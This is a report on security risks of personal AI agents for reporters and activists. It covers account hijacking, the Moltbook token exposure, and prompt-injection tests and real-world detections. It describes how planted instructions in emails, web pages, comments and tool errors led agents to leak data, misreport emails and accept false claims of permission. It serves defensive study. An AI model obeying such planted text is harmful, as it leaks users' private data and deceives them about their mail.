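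A company can also impose limits that its users cannot remove. In Trend Micro's comparison, which predates OpenClaw 2.0, ChatGPT's agent asked for approval before sending an email and refused to make bank transfers. OpenClaw did not require approval before each action, and owners could give it any permissions. Trend Micro concluded that OpenClaw suited only people who fully understood how to run it safely. In a February interview for *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the average user might want to stay away from it.

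How investigators obtain records depends on who holds them. A company may hand them over before the user knows of the demand. If the records exist only on the owner's computer, investigators have to approach the owner or seize the machine, and the owner can then go to court, as Hannah Natanson did. This is an advantage of a local model, but investigators who seize the computer may also get the agent's whole memory at once.

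The advantage shrinks if the owner rents a server. Censys found that at least 30% of the exposed installations appeared to run on Alibaba Cloud, although it warned that its scans might overstate the share. An activist in exile would need to know which governments can make demands of the hosting company, because the company could receive an order without the activist hearing about it.

Someone who runs their own agent also has to secure it. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 software issue reports about OpenClaw's security. It grouped 543 suggestions from users and developers into seven strategies and concluded that owners need several layers of defence. A newsroom with technical staff could maintain those layers, but a company's service with few permissions would probably protect a freelance reporter working alone better against strangers,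 even though the company could receive a demand for the reporter's records.

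## Posting rights: false statements from a trusted account

A false message in a private chat can deceive one contact or a small group, but a false post reaches all of an account's followers and anyone they pass it on to. In January 2024, criminals took over the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and moved the price of Bitcoin with a single post. They did this without an AI agent.

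### Thirty-one minutes at the SEC

At the time, investors were waiting for the SEC to decide on exchange-traded funds that hold Bitcoin and trade like ordinary shares. On 9 January, Eric Council Jr. used a forged identity card to get a replacement SIM card at a phone shop in Alabama. This fraud, known as a SIM swap, moves a victim's phone number to a phone the criminal controls. According to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*, Council then received the codes for resetting the account's password and passed them to his accomplices.

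At 4:11 p.m., one of the intruders announced in the name of the SEC's chair that the agency had approved the funds. According to the SEC's timeline (2024), staff warned the public from the chair's separate X account at 4:26. They deleted the false post and published a correction on the SEC's own account at 4:42. The intruders lost access sometime between 4:40 and 5:30, so they may still have been able to delete the correction when it appeared.

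Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the false post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*. Someone who bought on the false news and sold after the correction could have lost money, even though the SEC approved the funds the next day (Insurance Journal, 2024). The post was probably believable because many people expected the announcement. An attacker who could read an official's mail through an agent might learn which announcements were coming and choose an equally believable one to fake.

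Council pleaded guilty to conspiracy in February 2025. The judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $50,000, about what he admitted receiving for SIM swapping.

The SEC's account had no second login step when the criminals attacked. X's support staff had turned it off in July 2023 at the SEC's request, because SEC staff were having trouble getting into the account, and nobody turned it back on until after the attack. *Wyden, Lummis Urge Investigation into Hack of SEC Social Media Account*, a press release from Senator Ron Wyden, calls this failure "inexcusable". But a code sent by text message would have gone to the stolen phone number, so only a second step that didn't depend on that number, such as an authenticator app, would likely have kept the criminals out.

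The SEC publishes its decisions first on its own website and uses social media only to repeat them. Anyone who checked the site at 4:11 would have found no approval, but the price still moved. An official site helps people tell afterwards which statement was genuine, but it doesn't stop them from acting on a false one.

### Posting without the owner's password

An attacker can post from an account without its password or phone number if the owner has approved a program that can post. In *The Idiot Files*, web developer Coyier (2026) describes being tricked into giving such approval in November. Someone posing as an OpenAI employee congratulated Coyier on a new product and suggested a meeting. The meeting link led to a genuine appointment-booking site and then back to X, where an application asked for permission to use Coyier's account.

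Coyier later realised that the application had asked for far too many permissions. At the time, the OpenAI employee seemed to have built some AI tool for keeping track of contacts.

Whoever controlled the application then used it to post as Coyier. Friends warned Coyier right away, and Coyier cancelled the application's access, but it had already published a couple of "much worse" posts. Coyier deleted them, but other users still accused Coyier of being a scammer. Coyier also reported a user to X, which replied that the account had broken no rules.

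Attackers can also gain access to an account through an AI system that the platform runs. From about 17 April to the end of May 2026, attackers used Meta's AI-assisted support tool to take over Instagram accounts. They briefly posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Meta notified at least 20,225 people, according to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security).

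Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) attributes the incident to a bug in ordinary software, which failed to check that the email address receiving a password reset link belonged to the account. This was not a prompt injection. News reports said the attackers tricked the chatbot, while Meta insists that the tool itself worked as intended. Either way, the system lacked a deterministic control that would have rejected the address whatever the chatbot did. Meta switched off the tool the day it discovered the problem, and also cancelled the links. The intruders could not log in to accounts with a second login step, and even codes sent by text message would probably have been enough to stop them.

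### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, many of them running on OpenClaw, attracted a lot of attention in late January 2026. On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change nearly everything in its database. Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, had found the same error independently, and 404 Media reported it first.

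Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Moltbook exposed 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. An outsider with an agent's token could post, comment and send messages as that agent. Outsiders could also edit existing posts, which the researchers confirmed by changing one. Moltbook's first fix stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive data but not from editing posts. The site closed the last gap just over three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

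Only about 17,000 people were affected. They had registered all 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each. But some of them had a reputation to lose, and the site displayed owners' Twitter handles on their agents' profiles.

O'Reilly was particularly concerned about Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, O'Reilly asked readers to imagine Karpathy's agent promoting a cryptocurrency fraud or making inflammatory political statements, and predicted that "the correction would never fully catch up". Neither O'Reilly nor Wiz reported that anyone had posted falsely as Karpathy's agent.

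*Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Karpathy tested the system only in an isolated computing environment and advised others not to run it on their computers. Isolation protects the owner's files, but it could not protect an agent's public identity because Moltbook kept a copy of the token in its own database.

Repairing the database also doesn't cancel tokens that someone has already copied. O'Reilly assumed that Moltbook had not replaced the tokens, because doing so would have locked out every agent and the site might have had no way to send out new ones. If that was right, an outsider with an old token could have kept posting after the repair. To stop this, the agent's owner would have needed to replace the token or close the agent's account.

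### Planted instructions and public posts

No public report appears to describe planted instructions making an agent post from a real person's account outside tests. The closest real case involved a company's account. In May 2026, an attacker used messages on X to manipulate Grok, xAI's assistant, and a trading bot then transferred cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

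According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the trading bot's founder said the wallet was controlled entirely through Grok's X account. About 80% of the money later came back. Most people's posts don't move money, but the case shows the risk of letting one program treat another program's public posts as orders.

Researchers have used a test account to show that an AI assistant can be hijacked into posting. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a test in which a user asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to summarise a Reddit page. The assistant followed instructions planted in a comment on the page and found a login code in the user's mailbox. It then posted the code in the comment thread, according to Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*. The post was meant to leak private data, and it didn't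 have to look like something the user would write.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) describes a similar danger in a hypothetical case where someone has an agent research a topic and write social media posts about it. Instructions planted on a web page could lead the agent to include confidential information in a post that nobody checks before it goes out.

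The lack of known real cases is weak evidence that the danger is small, because an owner may blame a strange post on hackers and never learn that the agent wrote it. But attackers may also have had little need for planted instructions, because a SIM swap and a fraudulent application worked so well.

### Proving who wrote a post

A thief who reads someone's mail has a reason to keep quiet, so the owner may not find out for months. A false post is much easier to discover because everyone can see it. Coyier's friends noticed at once, and SEC staff responded within 15 minutes. But some readers act on the post or copy it before the owner can respond, and people who saw it may never see the correction.

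The owner also has to convince people that someone else wrote the words. The SEC managed this quickly. X confirmed the same day that someone had gained control of the account through a phone number, the phone company helped establish that it was a SIM swap, and Council eventually pleaded guilty. If someone posts a call to violence from an activist's account, the activist may get no statement from the platform and no help from the police, who may be the activist's opponents.

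A hijacked agent would make a false post even harder for the owner to disown. Nathan Hamiel, a security researcher quoted by Roytburg, says that such agents operate "as 'you'". The platform's records would show only that the post came from a program the owner had approved.

The best evidence would probably be the agent's log, if it keeps one, together with the email or web page it read just before posting. An owner should first cancel the agent's access so it can't post again, then save this evidence and a copy of the post before deleting anything. If the agent runs on the owner's computer, sceptics may say the owner could have edited the log. An AI company's records would be more convincing, but the company would have to release them.

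The same uncertainty could help someone who wants to take back a genuine statement. A minister who has posted an insult, or an executive who has revealed financial results too early, could blame the agent, and outsiders would have little to check the claim against. Each false excuse would make people less likely to believe an owner whose agent really was hijacked. Moltbook had an extreme form of this uncertainty, because people could post there as agents and the site had no way to tell them from real agents. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that on this new internet "there is no clear identity". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes how weak verification left identities ambiguous.

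Holding owners responsible for everything their agents post would remove the temptation to blame the agent, but it would also punish victims for attacks they could not have foreseen. It seems fairer to expect anyone who blames an agent to support the claim with the agent's log. Refusing to share it would not prove that they were lying, because a reporter's log, for example, might name confidential sources. In that case, an independent examiner could review it privately.

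### Approval, delay and separate accounts

As with private messages, the safest arrangement is to let the agent write drafts but not post them. The owner publishes the text through the platform's own app. Planted instructions could still put something false or private into a draft, but the agent could not publish it. This also simplifies disputes about authorship, because the owner cannot credibly claim that the agent published a post.

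An approval button inside the agent offers less protection because it relies on the owner's attention. Few of the testers in Anthropic's study refused a command, even when it was plainly dangerous. People may do better with posts, which are short, written in ordinary language and much less frequent than a coding agent's requests. The owner has to see the exact text, links and pictures to be posted, and the agent must not be able to change them after approval.

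Software could also hold each post for 15 minutes and notify the owner, but this works only if someone looks at the notification. SEC staff reacted within that time to a post that was already public, whereas a post waiting in a queue would have no readers to raise the alarm. The notification should go to a phone or a colleague's account that the agent can't access, or a hijacked agent might delete it or approve its own post. The wait would matter little for a link to a published article, but it could make the account useless to a reporter covering breaking news or an activist warning a crowd.

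None of these limits would have stopped the people who attacked the SEC and Coyier, because the limits apply only to posts made through the agent and the attackers had their own access to the accounts. The platform could delay every post, whichever program sent it, but an intruder who had taken over the whole account might be able to switch the delay off.

The agent could instead post from its own account, labelled as automated. A false statement there would reach fewer people and carry less authority. But Moltbook's agents had their own accounts, and O'Reilly still expected a false post by Karpathy's agent to damage Karpathy. The label helps most if the owner never uses that account for important statements, so readers don't expect to find them there.

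A second account for corrections may be more useful. The SEC was able to warn the public 16 minutes earlier because its chair had a separate account that the criminals did not control. For a person at risk, this account should have a different login and phone number, and no agent should have access to it. Followers need to know about it in advance, because a warning from an unfamiliar account could look like another fake.

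## How well agents resist planted instructions in tests

Researchers attack agents in test environments to measure how often the agents follow planted instructions, such as instructions to leak a file or post a false statement. Recent results range from no successes in 720 attempts against Claude Code, in the test that Anthropic commissioned, to success in 96.7% of cases against an email assistant built on another Claude model. Much of the difference comes from the attacks the testers used.

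### A public competition

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI models, held a three-week competition in which members of the public tried to hijack agents for a share of $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation advised on the scoring. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

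In each of the 41 scenarios, the agent had an ordinary task and the participant could write part of something the agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails. The participant had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Seven scenarios used only the first check, and two used only the second. Requiring the attack to stay hidden makes the test more realistic, because few users read anything beyond the reply.

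| Setting | Scenarios | What the agent worked with | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | Services such as email, shopping, health care and finance | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | Web pages, through screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | Collections of program files | 2.51% |

The success rates leave out four scenarios from a preliminary round. The tool-use setting, which is closest to an assistant that handles a reporter's mail, had the worst results. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding agents may have done better because their scenarios came from real coding sessions and so resembled the models' safety training.

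Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Even against Opus 4.5, participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of effective attacks. More capable models were not reliably more resistant, and the developer's training seemed to matter more than capability.

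The rates are hard to apply to a real attacker. Many participants were inexperienced, and every draft they tried counted as an attempt, which lowers the rates. But participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they needed to trigger, and the organisers had asked companies to switch off their additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attempt. This seems too strong, since a more skilled attacker might succeed more often than the average participant.

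Some attacks also worked in scenarios and on models other than their original target. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. The researchers also took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Targeting each victim takes less work when an attacker can reuse an attack with small changes.

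### Sixty-three email assistants

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, attacked email assistants that people can install. They searched GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and AI models, and found 63 working applications that connect a language model to a mailbox. They set up mailboxes with invented messages and sent them hostile emails, which an attacker could do knowing only the victim's address. They hijacked all 63, needing fewer than two attempts on average for the first success.

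A hijacked agent could do four kinds of harm, depending on its permissions:

- find private messages and send them to the attacker;
- look up the user's frequent contacts and send them fraudulent messages from the user's address;
- give the user a false account of an email;
- delete important mail or fill the drafts folder with junk.

Of the 63 applications, 57 could do all of this without asking the user. The other six required confirmation for sensitive actions, but this did not stop the agent from misreporting emails, because misreporting doesn't change anything in the mailbox. An executive who relies on a morning email summary could base a decision on a message that nobody sent.

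The researchers also ran 480 controlled trials on agents built with six language models, and the attacks succeeded in 353 of them (73.5%). The success rate ranged from 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for DeepSeek V3.2. Simpler, well-known attacks succeeded only about 5% to 8% of the time in the same setup, so testing with only those would have made the agents seem fairly safe. Of four popular spam and phishing detectors, the best flagged only 9.2% of the hostile emails.

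The attack worked because the agents acted on false claims in an email without checking them. Wu and colleagues effectively blocked it by adding a step that compared such claims with the actual state of the mailbox. None of the applications had such a step. The researchers reported their findings to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the risk.

The search would have missed assistants whose makers do not share them on these sites, so the results are weak evidence about the products of large companies. Those companies can afford more safeguards, although EchoLeak and ReLeak got past Microsoft's.

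### Requests that look legitimate

According to David C, prompt injection works because a language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) argues that separating them would not be enough. It gives the example of an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no disguised command, and the agent's decision should depend on whether the approval is real. An agent that ignored all such statements would not be fooled by a false claim of approval, but it could not process genuine refunds.

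Their argument draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether it is proper to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which people share it. A doctor may discuss a patient's illness with a specialist, for example, but not with the patient's employer. If an attacker lies about any of these circumstances and the agent believes the lie, a harmful action looks appropriate.

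To test whether filters could detect such lies, the researchers created 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, that clause claimed that the assistant already had permission to act. They scored each filter by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen hostile email as more suspicious than a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two filters made by Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59.

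This was a hard test for the filters, which developers had trained to recognise more obvious attacks. But a better filter would face the same difficulty if it received only the email. Whether the sentence "your assistant has permission to reply" is an attack depends on whether the user gave permission, and the email doesn't show that.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a short proof of this. Suppose a reporter's agent receives an email saying that the editor has approved sending some interview notes to an outside lawyer. The claim is true in one case, and an attacker made it up in the other. If everything the agent can observe is the same in both cases, it must send the notes with the same probability, *p*. It therefore wrongly sends them with probability *p* when the claim is false, and wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p* when the claim is true. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least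 one of them is 50% or more. A more intelligent model cannot do better, because it has no evidence to distinguish the two cases.

The researchers also attacked an email assistant that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked only for tasks such as summaries, and an attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email anyway. Emails written in advance worked in 0.67% of cases. When a second copy of the same model wrote new emails and revised them after each failure, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The best of these emails, unchanged, also worked in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

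The test did not measure whether the assistant would hand over confidential documents, which it might have guarded more carefully. Under its standing instructions, the assistant also had to send emails without asking the user first, which ruled out an obvious defence.

### Checking the claim elsewhere

The best reply to the argument is that an agent can verify a claim instead of relying on the email alone. It could look up the editor's approval in the newsroom's own records, check a digital signature or ask the reporter. If the check is trustworthy, the true and false cases no longer look identical and the proof does not apply, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge in their appendix. The extra step that protected Wu and colleagues' email agents is a practical example.

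Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian respond that attackers can invent unlimited stories, while each kind of check covers only some of them. They are right, but the agent's developers can limit its actions instead of checking every story. For example, ordinary software could block the agent from sending interview notes outside the newsroom until the reporter approves, regardless of the reason given in the email. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep outside text from controlling their actions.

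Such a rule will sometimes block a genuine request. The proof adds up the probabilities of the two mistakes but ignores how much harm each one does. For a reporter, sending notes to a lawyer an hour late is usually a small problem, but a source's name can't be taken back once an attacker has it, so it makes sense to accept many unnecessary refusals to avoid one leak. Requests for approval must still be rare enough for the reporter to read them properly, because few of the testers in Anthropic's study rejected a dangerous command.

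So the paper's title is right about an agent that must act alone on claims it cannot check. The proof does not show that every agent works this way, and people at risk can avoid setting theirs up like this.

Simply telling an agent its limits helps. In another experiment, with no attacker, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to write to someone outside the organisation, which was not permitted. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that external messages needed approval, neither model wrote to the outsider. GPT-5.2 still did so in 12% of cases, down from 65%, so an instruction is weaker than a limit enforced by software.

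### What system cards report

Companies publish some of their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Claude's results show clear progress. In the June card for Claude Fable 5, as reported by Digital Applied (2026), attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The testers adapted their attacks to the model and made 200 attempts per scenario. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark.

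Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model's system card again has a section on prompt injection. The results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1 give some idea of what to expect, but they don't measure the new model.

OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against attacks placed in outside content, failing about one test in 35 (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The model scored 99.99% against attacks addressed to it directly.

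These figures do not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a chemical misuse rate of 1.4% for Astra, which is the chance that a user who wants help with chemical weapons gets past the safeguards in one attempt. This rate does not measure whether a stranger's email could hijack Astra.

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the companies, because the tests used different tasks and attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell for 0.67% of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's prepared emails but 57.5% of Wu and colleagues' attacks, and their adaptive attacker beat it in nearly every scenario. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, is the only one known to include a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in finding weaknesses, but one successful attack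 is enough to show that the model was not immune, despite a perfect score elsewhere.

The percentages also do not measure harm, so a hijacked agent that mislabels an email counts the same as one that reveals a confidential source. A coding test does not show how an agent would behave in a mailbox with ten years of correspondence, and a test of the model alone does not account for the permissions an agent's owner has granted it.

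A model that rarely falls for ordinary prompt injection may still accept a believable lie. A review of the Mythos 5.1 system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorization among the model's relative weaknesses. This finding comes from a broader test of the model's behaviour, but the mistake is the same kind that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian studied.

### A hundred attempts

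If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | In 100 | In 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
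| 0.5%, the lowest in the competition | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 8.5%, the highest in the competition | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The absence of successful attacks on Claude Code in testing is good evidence that the true success rate was low, but it cannot show that the rate was zero. If the rate had been 0.4%, testers making 720 independent attempts would still have had about a 6% chance of seeing no success. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time.

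Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that ignores an email today will probably ignore a similar one tomorrow. Success rates may also differ widely between agents. If one agent in ten falls for 10% of attempts and the other nine never do, the average rate is 1%. But 100 attempts against a randomly chosen agent then have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because the agent is probably one of the nine that are immune. Owners usually cannot tell which kind of agent they have.

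Attackers can also learn from failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker had up to 45 attempts per scenario and succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. If each attempt had independently had the original 0.67% chance of success, it would have succeeded in about 26%. Most of this difference came from writing better emails from the start, since the first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The attacker also received detailed feedback after each failure, whereas someone who emails a stranger's agent may get no reply and not know why the attempt failed.

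Each failed attempt also risks discovery, since the agent may flag the email, the owner may notice it, or the mail provider may block the sender. If one failed attempt in 20 leads to a discovery that ends the campaign, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has only about a 17% chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts they plan. This protection disappears if the agent silently ignores attacks or if nobody reads its warnings.

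Training a model to resist attacks can reduce these warnings. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave two models 4,300 hostile emails and asked them to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent any of the emails the attackers wanted. But the original model flagged 89.8% of the attacks, while SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection, flagged 54.6%. For a person at risk, a warning is useful even when the attack fails, because it may be the first sign that someone is targeting them.

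### An attacker who does the research

Dziemian and colleagues point out that real attackers would have to find out separately what the competition's participants already knew, such as which tools the agent had and which email to target. This is reassuring for most people, because a criminal who sends the same message to a million addresses cannot study each recipient's assistant.

The test results are much less reassuring for someone like Keir Giles, whose attackers spent weeks on him. The operators in Anthropic's surveillance cases also compiled detailed files on the people they were interested in. Such attackers may already know who a reporter's editor is, what the reporter is investigating and where they plan to travel, and can use these details to make a false request believable.

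Research on the reporter does not reveal their conversations with the agent, its permissions, or any rules they have set. An attacker without this information may ask for something the agent cannot do, or send a message that does not fit its current task. But some details are not secret. The names of an agent's tools, for example, may be the same for everyone who uses the product.

In the email study, the attacker needed only an email address to reach the agent, which is another reason for caution. The researchers knew what kind of message they had put in the test mailbox, but an attacker might guess that a reporter's mailbox contains messages from sources, which the agent's own search function can then find.

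People at risk can make this research harder by not saying publicly which assistant they use or what it can access. This offers limited protection, since a colleague or an automated reply may reveal these details.

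## Attacks on assistants found in real use

Tests measure how often an agent follows planted instructions once it has read them, so they can't show how often anyone plants instructions for real agents. In 2026, several companies and one academic team looked for such instructions in real emails and web pages.

### Phishing emails written for two readers

On 7 October 2026, the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both recipients and their AI assistants. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the sample email looked like ordinary internal correspondence. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge a message by its sender's reputation. The email included a password-protected attachment and its password, making the attachment easy for the recipient to open but hard for email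 security software to inspect. Opening it would have led to stolen login details or malware.

The planted instructions gave the attackers a second chance if the recipient overlooked the email, because the assistant might call it legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. This works even on an agent that can only read mail. The victim still has to open the attachment, so it is not a zero-click attack, but an executive who works from summaries may open it without looking closely at the original message.

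Barracuda also described an invoice email with instructions for the assistant to add a false task to its summary, which was to change a supplier's payment details. The company recommends removing hidden text before an assistant reads a message and having a person approve payments and changes to supplier details. Approval helps only if that person checks the new details with the supplier, since the false request seems to come from their own assistant.

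Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no assistant that obeyed the instructions. Barracuda's *How attackers poison AI tools and defenses* (2025) had already reported malicious instructions hidden in harmless-looking emails. Attackers have therefore been trying this method for more than a year, but it is unclear whether it has worked.

### Millions of detections at Microsoft

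Microsoft (2026) published much more detailed numbers in September, based on a search of email for invisible characters. Attackers can use these characters to hide instructions for an assistant, because a language model can read them. The first version of the search kept matching harmless messages that contained the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales, which is made up of the same characters. After the researchers excluded these emojis, most of the remaining matches came from email security systems, mailbox providers and people testing the technique.

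The search flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day, and the daily count later peaked at 2.37 million. When the researchers read a sample of the messages, they found offers of business loans and no instructions to an AI. The senders had used the invisible characters to disguise words that spam filters look for. From the counts alone, this spam could easily have been mistaken for an enormous attack on AI assistants.

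This phishing campaign accounted for about 96% of the flagged messages. The rest came from unrelated senders, mostly email security systems and mailbox providers. The disguise did little to get the messages past Microsoft, whose other checks, such as sender and link reputation, caught over 99% of them.

A detection means only that a message contained certain characters. For the message to harm someone through their assistant, it would also have to contain instructions, and the assistant would have to read them, follow them and have permission to carry them out. Microsoft counted messages before any of these steps, so there could be millions of detections and no attacks on assistants.

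The search could also miss a real attack. Microsoft noticed the loan campaign because the daily count jumped, and one hostile email to one reporter would not cause a jump. The search would not flag a believable lie in ordinary text, such as the false claims of permission that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested. Microsoft's findings are good evidence that the senders behind this surge were not attacking assistants, but we can learn very little from them about emails written for a chosen person.

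Microsoft recommends removing invisible characters before a filter or an assistant processes the text. This deterministic control works against both uses of the characters, but not against instructions written in visible text.

### Planted instructions on web pages

Outsiders can study web pages much more easily than private email. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Software looked for known prompt injection phrases, Google's Gemini model sorted the matches by purpose, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

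Many of the genuine instructions were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Other site owners wanted assistants to add context to their summaries, recommend a business or stay away from the site. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and some tried to make an assistant delete the user's files. These mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

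Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the number of cases, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Google expects such attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers have begun to automate their work.

In an academic study from the same month, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). More than half of the phrases the software flagged were false alarms.

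Web pages with planted instructions for AI agents are still rare, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with such traps. At the rate in the study, an agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across planted instructions about once every three and a half years, but agents don't choose pages at random.

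Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 planted instructions. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI bots and 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, which means many sites had copied the same text.

Site operators had planted about 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl pages. Much of this appears to be a dispute between websites and the companies whose software reads them. Users had planted only 220 instructions, or 1.8%, in places such as comments. Brave's researchers used a comment in their test of the Comet browser because an attacker can post one without controlling the site.

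Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would have missed unusual wording. The archive also leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. Even a complete count would be a poor measure of the danger to one person, because an attacker who knows what that person's agent reads may need only one malicious page.

### Alibaba Cloud's questions to AI agents

A prompt injection can also come from a company whose service the user has chosen. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer who used an AI agent with the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing company. After about an hour of normal use, some ordinary queries returned errors containing instructions for the agent.

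The instructions called for the developer's email address and the computer's login name and public internet address. They also called for the names of the agent and model the developer was using, and the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools. None of this was needed to answer the queries.

On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud said that frequent requests from a user's agent had triggered a defence against automated abuse. It said the questions were meant to distinguish suspicious traffic from ordinary use, and that it would use the answers only for security. The company promised to use such countermeasures only with conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

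The explanation does not account for the developer also receiving the instructions after sending a single request. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace, but this is unconfirmed. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer did not send the requested information, and there is no public evidence that any other agent did. The company has not said whether it received any.

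Nothing indicates that Alibaba Cloud was targeting a particular person, but the same questions could expose an activist who works under a false name. The answers would also include the agent's tools and limits, which someone planning a targeted attack usually has to guess. The developer's checks suggested that the instructions came from Alibaba Cloud's real servers, so avoiding suspicious websites would not have helped. An agent therefore needs to treat even replies from a trusted service as untrusted, and software can block the agent from sending personal details to an address its owner has not approved.

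### No confirmed targeted case

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attacker compromising a named person at risk through their personal agent, or of a state-backed group compromising anyone this way. Hudson Rock's report of stolen OpenClaw files concerns one unnamed victim of ordinary malware, and the Grok wallet belonged to a company's account. By contrast, investigators have publicly identified Keir Giles as a victim of deception and Jelena Kontić and Vladan Đokić as victims of Pegasus.

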